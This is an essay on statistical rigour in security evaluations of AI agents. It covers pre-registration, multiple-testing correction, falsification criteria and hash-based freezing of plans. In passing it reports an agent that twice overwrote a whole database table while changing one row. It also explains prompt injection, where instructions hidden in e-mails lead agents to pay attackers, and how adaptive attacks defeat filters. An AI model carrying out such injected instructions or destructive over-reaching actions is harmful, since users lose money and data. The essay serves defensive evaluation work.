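# Pre-registration, multiple-testing correction and negative results in security evaluations of AI systems

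## How a security evaluation turns into many statistical tests

Pre-registration, multiple-testing correction and the reporting of negative results guard against findings that are due only to chance. Researchers who pre-register write down their hypotheses and analysis before they see any data. Researchers who correct for multiple testing require stronger evidence as they make more comparisons. Researchers who report negative results publish the defences that failed along with those that worked. Psychology adopted these practices during the 2010s, after many of its published findings had failed to replicate. Security evaluations of AI systems need them because one evaluation usually contains many more comparisons than its headline result suggests.

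### What an evaluation measures

A security evaluation is an experiment in which researchers attack a system and count how often the attacks work. A common target is the AI agent, a language model with access to tools, which might read a user's e-mail or make payments from a bank account. The model receives both the user's instructions and the e-mails as text, and it has no formal way to distinguish the user's instructions from those in a stranger's e-mail. In a prompt injection attack, the attacker exploits this weakness by hiding instructions in material that the agent will read.

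*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a simulated world for measuring such attacks, and much later work uses it. Its test tasks are grouped into four suites, each with its own simulated environment: workspace (e-mail, calendar, files), Slack messaging, travel and banking. A banking task might ask the agent to pay a bill, while the injected text tells it to send as much money as possible to the attacker. Pairing user tasks with attacker goals within each suite gave 629 test cases in the first version. After every run, code inspects the simulated account or inbox and records whether the attacker's goal was achieved. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the judge.

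The attack success rate is the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal. A defence is any measure meant to lower it, such as a filter, a prompt change or special training. Evaluators also measure usefulness on ordinary tasks, because an agent could stop every attack by refusing every request. In *AutoDojo* (2026), a fixed attack on the model DeepSeek-v4-Pro succeeded less than 10% of the time even with no defence. A filter named PIGuard cut that to zero, but the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed fell from 89.5% to 54.4%. Stronger, automatically generated attacks got past the same filter 8.2% of the time. Evaluators therefore vary the attack as well as the defence, and any setting that they vary on purpose is called a condition.

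### One comparison

Suppose researchers make 100 attack attempts on an undefended agent and 30 succeed. With a filter in place, 18 of 100 succeed. Another 100 attempts would have given somewhat different counts, partly because models respond differently from run to run and partly because the 100 cases represent a much larger set of possible attacks. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) formally treat an attack success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, and "this system is safer" as a claim about that probability. Supporting such a claim requires at least a hypothesis test.

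A hypothesis test starts from the null hypothesis, which here is that the filter makes no difference. The p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis were true. For 30 against 18, a standard test of two proportions gives p = 0.047. Researchers choose a significance level beforehand, by convention 5%, and reject the null hypothesis when p falls below it, so by this test the filter counts as effective. (The p-value is not the probability that the filter is useless, though people often read it that way.)

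The test can reject a true null hypothesis, which is a false positive, or miss a real effect, which is a false negative. At the 5% level, a worthless defence produces a false positive about 5% of the time. Power is the probability of detecting an effect of a stated size if it exists. If the filter truly lowers attack success from 30% to 18%, an experiment with 100 attempts with the filter and 100 without will detect the difference only about half the time.

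### From one comparison to twenty-four

Suppose a team runs an ordinary study of two defences, a filter on incoming documents and a rewritten system prompt (the standing instructions given to an agent before any task). It uses two suites, banking and e-mail, and two models. It also uses three attack conditions: a plain injected instruction, the same instruction disguised as a system message, and the same instruction split across two documents. The team compares each defence with no defence for every combination of suite, model and attack condition. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 comparisons, each with its own test.

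If neither defence has any effect, 24 tests at the 5% level produce 24 × 0.05 = 1.2 false differences on average. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false difference is 1 − 0.95^24, or 71%. Some of these errors will make a defence look harmful, and a team is less likely to base a paper on those. The chance of at least one error that makes a defence look helpful is still about 46%.

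The tests in this study are not quite independent. The 24 comparisons share twelve groups of undefended runs, so if the undefended agent happens to do badly in one group, both defences look good there. This sharing leaves the average number of false positives at 1.2 but makes them more likely to occur together, so the chance of at least one is somewhat below 71%. Stefan and Schönbrodt (2023), in *Big little lies*, simulated the same effect for experiments with several outcome measures. Choosing among ten uncorrelated outcomes raised the false-positive rate to roughly 40%, as the formula predicts. Correlated outcomes raised it less, and larger samples did not reduce it.

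Before collecting data, the team can reduce the number of tests by declaring one attack condition primary, such as the disguised instruction, and can base its claims on that condition alone. This leaves 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 tests and a 34% chance of at least one false difference. The team still reports the other 16 comparisons in the paper. Reducing the 34% chance to 5% requires a correction procedure.

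The 24 comparisons also cover attack success only. Testing usefulness without an attack adds 8 more, and testing usefulness under attack adds another 24.

| Tests, all of defences with no effect | False differences on average | Chance of at least one, if independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 5% |
| 8 (one primary attack condition) | 0.4 | 34% |
| 24 (all attack conditions) | 1.2 | 71% |
| 56 (with both usefulness measures) | 2.8 | 94% |

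Published studies are often larger than the invented one. In *Injection-Execution Dissociation*, Leong (2026) used 5,040 runs to test six defences on nine models against instructions that an agent stores in its memory and acts on in a later session. Leong registered 115 comparisons before collecting data, and 108 remained after the removal of cases in which the attack never succeeded against the undefended agent. If none of the defences had any effect, 108 tests at the 5% level would produce 5.4 false positives on average. *SkillShield* (2026), which evaluates security instructions for coding agents, makes 60 comparisons on each of two kinds of task.

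### Tests that no reader sees

Readers often cannot count the tests behind a result. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, called the decisions an experimenter makes during a study, such as what to measure, which data to drop and when to stop, "researcher degrees of freedom". Each option the researcher tries and discards is another test. In their simulations, which contained no real effect, four common degrees of freedom each raised the false-positive rate from 5% to between 7.7% and 12.6%. Using all four together raised it to 61%. They thought the usual cause was ambiguity in these decisions combined with the researcher's wish for a result, rather than malice.

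Security evaluations allow similar freedoms, and the choice of scoring rule may be the largest. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) studied jailbreaks, which are attacks that get a model to comply with harmful requests. They reviewed 76 papers, only five of which had developed their own definition of harm, and then ran eight automatic evaluators from that literature on identical outputs. Under one attack, measured success ranged from 1.9% to 7.7% depending on the evaluator. Moving the cutoff on one five-point scale changed the rate from 4.6% to 1.3%. One evaluator made Llama-2 look weaker than Llama-3, and another made Llama-3 look weaker than Llama-2, while labels from a single human annotator showed almost no difference. The second gap stayed significant even after a correction for multiple tests, which accounts for chance but not for a bad scoring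 rule. That gap came mostly from an evaluator that flagged refusals as harmful because they mentioned bombs.

Checks written in code leave less room for this, but they still leave some. *Render Before Reading* (2026) scores the same 130 AgentDojo cases under a strict rule, which requires the attacker's goal to be achieved with the exact arguments, and under a relaxed one. Having three possible verdicts leaves more room. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), in *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, audited their own filter, which can allow a request, block it or refer it to a person. On the same records, one configuration wrongly flagged 11.70% of harmless requests if referrals count as flags, and 1.51% if only blocks do.

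The number of tries per attack matters just as much. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a published comparison in which one jailbreak method scored 89% and another scored 31%. The first method had 392 tries at each request and counted as successful if any of them worked, whereas the second had only one try. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries.

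Researchers also choose which test cases to use and how to average them. The version of AgentDojo in *SecOPD* (2026) has 949 cases, 560 of them in the workspace suite, so workspace results make up most of an average over all cases but not of an average over suites. *Render Before Reading* used 130 cases from the same benchmark. *SecInfer* (2025) used two randomly chosen attacker goals from the Slack suite because the model under test was poor at ordinary tasks in the other suites. That reason is sensible and stated in the paper, but readers have a problem when a team tries three subsets and mentions only one. The same problem arises with settings. Under the default system prompt, no attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded in *Render Before Reading*, often because the agent put off payments whose details were incomplete, so the experimenters switched to a prompt that tells the agent to act without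 asking. If they had not disclosed the switch, readers could not have known how many prompts were tried before the one in the paper.

Excluding runs is sometimes unavoidable, because connections fail and the scoring code cannot parse some replies, but it rarely leaves the results unaffected. Leong's rule drops comparisons with a 0% baseline, where a defence cannot reduce attack success but can increase it. One model in that study went from 0% attack success without a defence to 100% with one, although the result did not recur after a restart.

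Stopping time is the last of these freedoms and the easiest to overlook. A team that checks the p-value as runs come in, and stops once it falls below 0.05, is running a new test at every check. Simmons and colleagues simulated a researcher who starts with 10 observations per group, tests after each additional observation per group and gives up at 50. That researcher finds a "significant" effect 22% of the time when none exists. The choice of test can also change the result. For the 30 against 18 successes above, the two-proportion test gives a p-value of 0.047, while the equally respectable Fisher's exact test gives about 0.07.

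Methodologists have names for the ways people use this freedom. Selective reporting is running several analyses and publishing only the favourable ones. P-hacking, in Stefan and Schönbrodt's broad definition, is anything a researcher does to turn a non-significant p-value into a significant one. The researcher keeps the claim and adjusts the analysis until the result supports it. In hypothesising after the results are known, or HARKing, the researcher instead changes the claim to fit the results. The team with 24 comparisons might find that its filter appears to work only in banking, on one model, against split instructions, and then write an introduction explaining why filters suit exactly that case. Publication bias is the same selection applied to whole papers.

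Language models make all of this easy, because an evaluator can rewrite a prompt and have new data within the hour, whereas a psychologist who wants another analysis may need more participants. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) describes p-hacking in this setting as tuning the prompt, the sampling settings or the output format until the desired result appears. It adds that such a result can look reproducible, because anyone who reruns the published configuration may well get the published answer. Even accurate automatic labelling can lead to false findings. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) reports several labelling tasks on which models scored above 0.93 on F1, a standard accuracy measure with a maximum of 1, but the risk of a wrong statistical conclusion was still better than even.

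### How common the faults are

Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens in AI security research. Bell and Kampman (2021), in *Perspectives on machine learning from psychology's reproducibility crisis*, cite a survey of more than 2,000 psychologists in which 67% admitted to selective reporting and 54% to HARKing, and they suggest a similar survey for machine learning. *Questionable Practices in Machine Learning* (Leech, Vazquez and colleagues, 2024) catalogues 44 practices. Several correspond closely to the freedoms above, including "subset hacking" (changing the subset of a benchmark until one's method wins), "harness hacking" (picking the evaluation code after seeing results) and the "file drawer" (leaving negative results unpublished). The catalogue shows that these practices can occur, but Leech and colleagues say it does not estimate how often they do.

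*Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the 2026 Network and Distributed System Security Symposium, is the closest thing to a count for AI security. It covers all 72 papers centred on language models that eight leading security and software-engineering conferences published in 2023 and 2024. Two reviewers independently checked each paper for nine pitfalls, then resolved their disagreements. Every paper had at least one pitfall, and the papers themselves discussed only 15.7% of the instances.

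| Pitfall | Papers with the pitfall clearly present | Relation to statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training data from the internet | 3 | None |
| Unchecked labels from a language model | 8 | Errors in the outcome itself |
| Leakage of test data into training | 15 | Inflated scores, but no fault in the test |
| Training on model-generated data | 10 | None |
| Spurious correlations | 4 | A real association, wrongly interpreted |
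| Input cut off by the model's length limit | 14 | None |
| Sensitivity to the prompt | 13 | One prompt stands in for many |
| Conclusions about models not tested | 14 | Generalisation beyond the sample |
| Model version not identified | 53 | None directly; blocks replication |

None of the nine pitfalls is multiple testing, low power or selective reporting. The closest are unchecked labels, spurious correlations and prompt sensitivity, and drawing conclusions about untested models is a kind of sampling error. The others concern data, engineering and documentation. The finding that all 72 papers had a pitfall is therefore little evidence about uncorrected tests, which the reviewers were not looking for. A large part of that finding comes from papers that did not identify the model version.

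That documentation fault can still produce a false finding. Evertz and colleagues ran the same 16 types of attack, 1,000 attempts in all, on two snapshots of GPT-3.5 Turbo. The attacks succeeded 4.63% of the time on one and 16.11% on the other. If a team tested an ineffective defence on the less vulnerable snapshot, measured its undefended baseline on the more vulnerable one, and recorded both under the same model name, it would report a large and highly significant improvement.

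There is some evidence that p-hacking does less damage than its frequency suggests. In *The Extent and Consequences of P-Hacking in Science*, Head, Holman and colleagues (2015) text-mined published papers and found signs of p-hacking throughout science, but its effect looked weak compared with the real effects under study. P-hacking probably also has little effect on the results for the strongest defences. In Leong's experiment, removing the agent's memory-recall tool reduced attack success to zero on eight of nine models, which chance cannot plausibly explain. The risk of a misleading result is greater when a defence lowers attack success by a few points, on one suite or one model, in a paper with dozens of comparisons.

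## What a falsification criterion must state

A falsification criterion is a written statement, made before the experiment, of which outcome would make the evaluators give up their claim. Most claims about defences are too vague for any result to contradict, so evaluators need to rewrite them first.

Suppose the team with the 24 comparisons writes "the filter reduces attacks" before it collects data. If the filter fails in the banking suite, the team can point to a success in the e-mail suite. If it fails in both, it may still have worked on one model or against split instructions. If attack success falls from 30% to 29%, that also counts as a reduction. Some result will nearly always fit the claim, so the team will rarely have to give it up.

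### The parts of a criterion

The table turns the vague claim into a criterion for one combination of suite, model and attack condition. All its numbers are invented.

| Part | What the team writes |
|---|---|
| Claim | In the banking suite, on the first model, the filter lowers attack success by at least 10 percentage points when the injected instruction poses as a system message |
| Quantity measured | Share of cases in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal with the exact arguments, with one try per case and code as the judge |
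| Unit of analysis | One banking task with one attacker goal; 400 such cases |
| Comparison | The same agent, model version, system prompt and cases without the filter |
| Smallest effect that matters | A drop of 10 points in attack success |
| Limit on lost usefulness | A loss of at most 5 points in the share of ordinary tasks completed, measured on 800 tasks |
| Decision rule and wording | One rule and one sentence for each possible outcome |

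The definition of the quantity has to include the number of tries. When the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran attacks with five different goals on AgentDojo, they succeeded 57% of the time on average with a single try and 80% when the testers repeated each attack 25 times (*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, 2025). The five goals also differed widely in how often attackers reached them and in how much harm they would do. A filter could lower the average by stopping only harmless attacks, so a team that cares mainly about stolen money should count only attacks that try to steal it.

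The unit of analysis is whatever a team counts as one independent observation. Suppose the team writes 40 banking tasks and runs each ten times. It has 400 results, but if each task nearly always ends the same way, they hold little more information than 40 would. The margin of error on an attack success rate of 30% is about 4.5 points with 400 independent observations and about 14 with 40. A team that doesn't specify the unit in advance can choose the smaller margin after seeing the results.

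The criterion must state the smallest effect that matters because a test against zero shows only whether the filter has any effect. The earlier drop from 30 successes in 100 to 18 passed such a test, but its 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true drops that fit the data, runs from 0.3 to 23.7 percentage points. A drop of 0.3 points would be too small to justify installing the filter. The team should base its threshold on the cost of running the filter and the harm a successful attack would do, not on the smallest effect its experiment can detect.

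*The Same Zero* (Yin, 2026) shows why the criterion also needs a limit on lost usefulness. One agent had a hardened system prompt and a keyword filter. The other had fixed limits on what it could pass to its tools and a confirmation gate, which blocks risky actions unless the platform has recorded the user's consent. No attack succeeded against either agent, but the first completed none of the 20 harmless tasks and the second completed all of them.

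The team must also run enough ordinary tasks to test the limit. Suppose the agent completes 88% of them without the filter and 87% with it. With 400 tasks, the interval for the loss runs from −3.6 to 5.6 points, so the team could not rule out a loss of more than 5 points. With 800 tasks, the interval ends at 4.2 points, which would rule out a loss that large.

The decision rule then assigns every possible result to one of four outcomes. In all the examples below except the last row, attacks succeed in 120 of 400 cases without the filter. The intervals simplify by treating the runs with and without the filter as independent, although both use the same cases.

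| Outcome | Rule | Example | Sentence written in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | The whole interval for the drop lies above 10 points, and the whole interval for lost usefulness lies below 5 | 48 successes with the filter: a drop of 18 points (12.5 to 23.5) | "The filter lowered attack success by at least 10 points here, within the usefulness limit." |
| Refuted | The whole interval for the drop lies below 10 points, or the whole interval for lost usefulness lies above 5 | 108 successes: a drop of 3 points (−3.3 to 9.3) | "The filter does not do what we claimed." |
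| Inconclusive | Any other valid result | 72 successes: a drop of 12 points (6.1 to 17.9) | "We cannot say whether the filter meets the criterion." |
| Test invalid | Attacks succeed in fewer than 20% of cases without the filter, or an instrument check fails | 32 successes without the filter, 8 with it | "This experiment could not test the claim." |

The team first checks whether the test is valid. If attacks succeed only 8% of the time against the undefended agent, no filter can lower that rate by 10 percentage points, so readers could learn nothing about the filter from a poor result.

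These rules are strict. With 72 successes, the verdict under them is "inconclusive", even though the best estimate is a 12-point drop and the interval excludes zero. A team could reasonably choose a laxer rule that requires only a best estimate above 10 points and an interval above zero. The same data would then support the claim, provided the usefulness limit held. Either rule is defensible if the team adopts it before the experiment, but choosing between them afterwards would be p-hacking.

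The team writes a criterion for each of the other three combinations of suite and model, and decides in advance what it will claim if the results disagree. It might call the filter effective in general only if the filter meets all four criteria, and otherwise list where it worked and where it did not. Disagreement is likely enough to plan for. In AgentDojo's banking suite, Yin's gate and limits cut attack success from 4.3% to 0.5%, but in the other three suites Yin found no difference beyond noise. When attacks succeed only 4.3% of the time without the defence, a 10-point threshold makes no sense, so a team would set its threshold as a proportion, such as halving the rate. The gate also lowered usefulness in banking by 6.9 points. Yin describes that loss as bounded, but a deployer who could accept a loss of only 5 points might have rejected the defence.

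### Where the criterion fits in a project

In *PREP-Eval* (2026), Carro, Burnell and colleagues set out what they believe is the first comprehensive step-by-step protocol for AI evaluations. They modelled its structure on CRISP-DM, a widely used sequence of phases for data-mining projects. Evaluators begin with the goals of the evaluation, then design it, then write a project plan. They register after this third stage, before carrying out the plan. Each stage has its own sub-stages and documentation to fill in.

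After registration, evaluators may still return to an earlier stage, and a first round of results may lead them to new goals and a second round. They must document and justify each departure from the plan, so that readers can see when the results influenced a change of goals. Carro and colleagues wrote the protocol mainly for small and medium-sized teams, and they demonstrate it on six use cases. They complain that the largest developers say very little, in the reports they publish with new models, about why they chose their tests or whether they ran others and left them out.

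The filter's criterion fits this order well. The claim and usefulness limit belong with the goals; the quantity, unit and comparison with the design; and the sample sizes, decision rule and four sentences with the plan. PREP-Eval covers any kind of AI system, including delivery robots and customer-service bots, so a security team has to supply its own thresholds.

### What official guidance asks evaluators to fix

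The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is preparing a guide called NIST AI 800-2. CAISI, a centre within NIST, invited comments on the first draft from 30 January to 31 March 2026 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. NIST appears not to have published a final version by early December 2026. The draft's three parts cover defining objectives and selecting benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. *NIST benchmark reliability*, a comment on the draft from Princeton, reports that the first two practices are to define clear objectives and then to choose benchmarks that meet them. It also quotes NIST's statement that the guide concentrates on measuring what models can do, although many of the practices also apply to properties such as robustness.

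In July 2026, nine countries and the European Union issued a shorter guide, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*. It builds on the NIST draft and is meant for outside evaluators who run existing tests. The Network advises them to define precisely in advance what they are measuring and what they are leaving out, to write down what they expect each benchmark to measure, and, where possible, to calculate how many test items they need.

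The Network also recommends dividing the test items into three separate sets: a handful for first experiments, 70–80% for tuning prompts and settings, and the remaining 20–30% for the final result only. The Network calls tuning and reporting on the same items one of the most common and consequential mistakes in this kind of work.

In its glossary, the Network describes pre-registration as "considered best practice". Its version requires more than most, because evaluators review and approve both the experiments and draft reports of the results before they start setting up the model under test. The four sentences in the filter's criterion are a short draft report of this kind.

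Security teams can use only part of this advice, because the Network's guide excludes red-team testing (attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses), evaluations of agents, and the interpretation of results. A prompt injection test of an agent is both red-team testing and an agent evaluation, and a decision rule is a way of interpreting results. The Network says many of its practices carry over to agents, so a security team can take its definitions and its division of test items from the guide, but it has to work out its own thresholds and verdicts.

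### Criteria written after a failed pilot

*The Model Proposes, the Code Disposes* (Moutesidis, 2026) shows how different a study can look when its author must commit to criteria. The study tests an agent that searches practice web applications for security holes. Before a finding enters the agent's report, a second model checks it against the evidence, and ordinary code enforces the verdict. Moutesidis asked what this checking stage contributes.

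The first attempt was a pilot with five versions of the agent and three runs of each. One version was complete, and each of the others lacked one safeguard. Moutesidis wrote the scoring rubric after inspecting the runs, and the pilot's write-up called the main comparison "clean". Moutesidis then had a language model review the pilot with instructions to break the result. The review found four faults:

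- The scoring program sorted findings by keywords tuned to the titles that these 15 runs had produced. In 7 of the 15 runs it marked a finding as false although the system's own log treated the same finding as real.
- A change in how the evidence was packaged for scoring moved the complete agent from the worst score of the five versions to the best. The scores of the version without the checker stayed the same.
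- Every run of the complete agent had beaten every run without the checker, which sounds decisive. But six equally good runs can fall into two groups of three in 20 ways, and in two of those ways one group wins completely. The chance is 10% per pair of versions, and five versions make ten pairs, so chance alone should produce about one complete separation. The pilot contained exactly one.
- The prompt for one version told the model that it was taking part in a controlled experiment.

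Moutesidis discarded the pilot's comparisons and registered a new study of the checking stage alone. It had ten runs with the stage and ten without, each on a fresh copy of one application, in a random order fixed beforehand. The plan allowed exclusions only for infrastructure failures, and no runs were excluded. A second registered study, with 40 runs on two applications, separated the model that checks findings from the coded rules that act on its verdicts.

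| Registered criterion | Result | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| The stage removes more findings before the report (first study) | Median of 2 per run against 0, p = 0.00003 | Supported, though the prediction took little risk |
| The stage raises the share of true findings in the report (first study) | Median of 47.1% against 35.3%, p = 0.0087 | Provisional; a model judged which findings were true |
| The checking model removes findings without the coded rules (second study) | p = 0.004 after correction for two tests | Supported |
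| The model and the rules affect each other's benefit (second study) | p = 0.72 | Inconclusive, with five runs per version on each application |
| The complete agent keeps at least 90% of true findings (second study) | 76 of 81 kept; lower bound 87.5% | Not shown |
| All versions find equally many known holes, within one (second study) | Identical medians | Supported |

The first criterion could hardly have failed, because switching off the stage that removes findings almost always reduces the number removed. The tiny p-value is therefore little evidence of whether the stage is any good. The second criterion was a riskier prediction, and its result is more interesting. Moutesidis treats that result as only supporting evidence until a person has judged the same findings without knowing which version produced them.

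The 90% criterion best shows why the decision rule should be written down. The agent kept 76 of 81 true findings (93.8%), which most authors would report as meeting a 90% threshold. But Moutesidis had required 95% confidence that the true rate was at least 90%, which meant keeping at least 78 of the 81, and so reported the criterion as not met. Under the filter's four outcomes, this result would be inconclusive, because the data also fit a true rate well above 90%.

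Moutesidis had also promised to give the null result on the interaction the same prominence as the positive one, and did so. The first study's log lists six departures from the plan. In the most serious, Moutesidis added a sentence to both prompts after run 11 because the agent had twice overwritten every row of a database table while trying to change one. The stage removed more findings both before and after that change. The other five were a gap in the masking of passwords, new behaviour in the underlying software, one oversized data extraction, a leftover file from an earlier run, and a suspected network contact that turned out not to have happened.

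### A precise criterion with the wrong comparison

A team can register an exact threshold, pass it, and still be wrong about what it measured. In *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to test whether it could detect an injected instruction in a web page before the agent acted on it. They used 80 recorded web tasks and planted the instructions in three places: a visible banner, the page's underlying text and a tool's output.

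They measured success by AUC, the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen attacked step a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. On 24 April 2026, before training any probe on real data, they registered the probe and five thresholds. The probe then scored 0.998 on banners, 0.705 on page text and 0.771 on tool output.

One registered threshold required the probe's AUC for attacks to exceed its AUC for harmless inserts, such as a maintenance banner, by at least 0.20. For banners the gap was 0.46, so the probe passed easily. A reader might conclude that the probe recognises malicious content.

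The score of 0.998 made Li and colleagues suspicious, so they added a stricter control. They replaced the malicious text with scrambled characters of the same length, position, font and colour. The probe separated these scrambled banners from clean pages with the same AUC of 0.998, but it separated malicious banners from scrambled ones with an AUC of 0.489, no better than guessing. The harmless banners in the registered test had differed from the malicious ones in colour, length and style, so the probe could have separated them using those differences rather than the meaning of the text.

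For the two kinds of text attack, Li and colleagues added an even simpler check. They gave a small classifier four facts about each step: its number, the length of the task, the length of the prompt and the change in that length from the clean version. The classifier reached an AUC of 1.000 and beat the probe, which used 107,520 features. Planting text always lengthens the prompt, so the perfect score follows from the design, and the test cannot show whether a detector responds to malicious meaning.

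Neither of these controls was in the registered plan, and Li and colleagues list both among five deviations. They also planted an instruction in every task, although the plan's default was 25%. The last two deviations concern registered thresholds that they could not use. One required a measure of how the agent's actions drift after an attack, but the replay supplied the correct action at every step, so the drift was always zero. The other concerned blocking suspicious steps, but the model produced a valid action only 0.5% of the time, too rarely for a meaningful result. A short trial run before registration would probably have exposed both problems.

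The decision rule must state whether a threshold applies to the estimate or to its interval. Another threshold in the plan required a crude one-number summary of the activations to score no more than 0.60. It scored 0.634, with an interval from 0.584 to 0.662. Li and colleagues report a failure on the estimate and an equivocal result on the interval.

Li and colleagues conclude that the probe distinguishes clean pages from pages with this kind of insert, but that the data do not show that it detects malicious content. They also do not claim that it fails to do so. The AUC was 0.718 against harmless instructions in matching banners, so the probe may respond partly to meaning, though the test used only five harmless phrases. The comparison with scrambled text covers only 20 tasks, and its interval runs from 0.327 to 0.647, so a moderate effect remains possible. These post hoc analyses weaken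 the headline result, whereas such analyses usually make it look stronger. The paper's argument still depends on them, however, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that confirming it would require fresh data or a new test.

### Predictions that survive every result

Yin used a lighter form of registration, the prediction card. The cards come from a scheme that sorts defences by whether their verdict rests on the model's own judgement, a fixed rule, an objective record or a formal guarantee. Each card lists a defence's level in that scheme, its predicted behaviour and the attack that should break it. Yin froze 16 cards before consulting the outcome data.

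Yin reports the outcomes of 12 cards and acknowledges that the other four are missing. Ten of the 12 predictions about behaviour held, and in the remaining two cases Yin had put the defence at the wrong level. Yin summarises this as ten hits out of ten. If the two misclassifications count as misses, the score is 10 of 12, and if the four missing cards also failed, it is 10 of 16. Nothing suggests that the missing cards failed, but with a fixed scoring rule, readers would not have to work out which score applies.

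Yin writes of one of the two misclassifications that the "mismatch is evidence for, not against, the protocol", because it showed the scheme correcting itself. That may fairly describe how the scheme developed, but if both hits and misses support the scheme, no card can count against it. A falsification criterion would have stated how many misses, or which kind, would oblige Yin to abandon the scheme.

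The cards also differ in how easily their predictions could have failed. Six concerned defences whose results other researchers had already published, so their value depends on Yin not having known those results. Four of the hits rest on evidence from abstracts. Five later cards are stronger because Yin froze them before running the tests, and all five predictions held. In one of them, Yin predicted which variant of an attack the keyword filter would miss, and why.

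One of Yin's other predictions cannot be falsified. The hardened prompt withstood seven rounds of attack on DeepSeek, the model under test, with the attacker rewriting its text after each failure. Yin still expects the prompt to break "under an attack strong enough to defeat DeepSeek's refusal behavior", but any attack that fails is by definition not strong enough. The prediction would be testable if it specified the attacker's resources, for example 50 rounds.

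### Attackers who adapt

Many security researchers would object, with good reason, that nobody can register attacks in advance, because real attackers study a defence and change their methods until something works. When CAISI tested an agent built on a Claude 3.5 Sonnet model, the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed attacks against that particular model, and the strongest succeeded 81% of the time. In Yin's experiments, fixed attacks got past the keyword filter 20% of the time, and attacks rewritten over seven rounds got past it 83% of the time. A team that had registered only fixed attacks would have badly overestimated the security of both systems.

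The objection only rules out registering a list of attacks. A team can still register the procedure that produces them. The procedure fixes the attacker's budget, the rule for choosing the final attack and the rule for stopping, and the team scores the chosen attack on tasks the attacker has never used. CAISI's testers also used separate tasks for scoring. They developed their attacks on a random subset of the tasks in the workspace suite and measured the 81% on the rest, so the figure cannot come from attacks that merely fitted the tasks used to build them. The new attacks also worked in the other three suites.

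For the filter, the team could write 500 banking tasks and set 400 of them aside at random, leaving 100 for the attacker to work on. (The Network's guide suggests putting most items in the tuning set, but adds that absolute numbers usually matter more than percentages.) The attacker may query the agent 2,000 times, but the search ends early after ten rounds without improvement. The team takes the attack that did best on the 100 development tasks and scores it once on the 400. The attacker gets a separate search with the same budget against the agent without the filter. If the attacker adapted only to the filtered agent, the undefended baseline would be too low, and the filter would look worse than it is.

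The selection rule matters because the highest score among several attacks is partly due to luck. Suppose five attacks all have a true success rate of 30%, and the team tries each on 100 held-out tasks. If the results are independent, the highest of the five scores will be about 35% on average. Choosing the attack on the development tasks and scoring it once on the held-out tasks removes this bias.

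The objection still holds in part, because a supported claim now covers only attackers with up to 2,000 queries, and a determined attacker may have far more. The evaluation team therefore has to state the budget in the claim, as in "against an attacker with 2,000 queries". A refutation also applies to attackers with larger budgets, since they can do everything that an attacker with a smaller budget can. Human red teams are harder to specify, because one expert may achieve more in 40 hours than another does in 400. The evaluation team can still register the number of red teamers, their experience and their hours, and keep the scoring tasks away from them.

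## Freezing the plan and recording changes to it

A falsification criterion protects readers only if they can tell that it existed before the results. The team with 24 comparisons could write its criterion after the experiment and date it the week before. To rule this out, evaluators freeze the plan, which means saving a version that nobody can alter unnoticed. They also need someone else to record the date, and they log every later change.

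### What a hash proves

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. SHA-256, the usual method, turns a file of any length into 64 characters. The fingerprint of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody has published a way to construct two files with the same SHA-256 fingerprint. If the team publishes the fingerprint of its plan and later releases the plan, any reader can recompute the fingerprint and confirm that the file is unchanged.

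However, the hash contains no date, so it doesn't show whether the team computed it before or after the experiment. Most researchers keep their code in Git, a system that stores each saved version (a "commit") with a hash and a date. Each commit's hash also depends on the commit before it, so altering an old version changes every later hash. But the date comes from the author's computer, and an author who holds the only copy can rebuild the history with different dates. *Layered Mutability* (2026) describes its registration, a rule in a private repository, as self-asserted for this reason. The plan for its next study is to post a hash to a public timestamp service before the run.

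File dates are even weaker evidence of when a plan was written. One of the registrations in *Conflicting Supervision Moves Commitment, Not Capability* (2026) had no commit before the run, only a file date on a shared disk. The researchers overwrote that date when they later added the outcome to the same file, so their own statement is the only evidence that the plan came almost five hours before the result.

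### Who vouches for the date

A registry keeps its own copy of the plan and records when it arrived. Researchers mostly use the Open Science Framework (OSF) and AsPredicted. They can embargo an OSF registration, keeping it private until a set date. This suits security work because attackers could learn from a public plan which attacks a defence has been built to stop.

*What Does a Harness Repair?* (Xu and Chen, 2026) reports four studies of how the prompts and settings around a fixed language model change its scores. The freeze times of the first three plans are recorded only in Xu and Chen's private repository. They published those plans with hashes, which they acknowledge let readers check which file was frozen but not when. OSF recorded the fourth plan at 07:23 UTC on 3 November 2026, four minutes before Xu and Chen committed it to their own repository.

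Researchers can also register hashes alone. *What Remains Without Leaking Test Labels?* (2026) registered the hashes of its study files with OSF at four milestones in October 2026, and the registrations were made public with the paper. Only private records show when later follow-up work was done.

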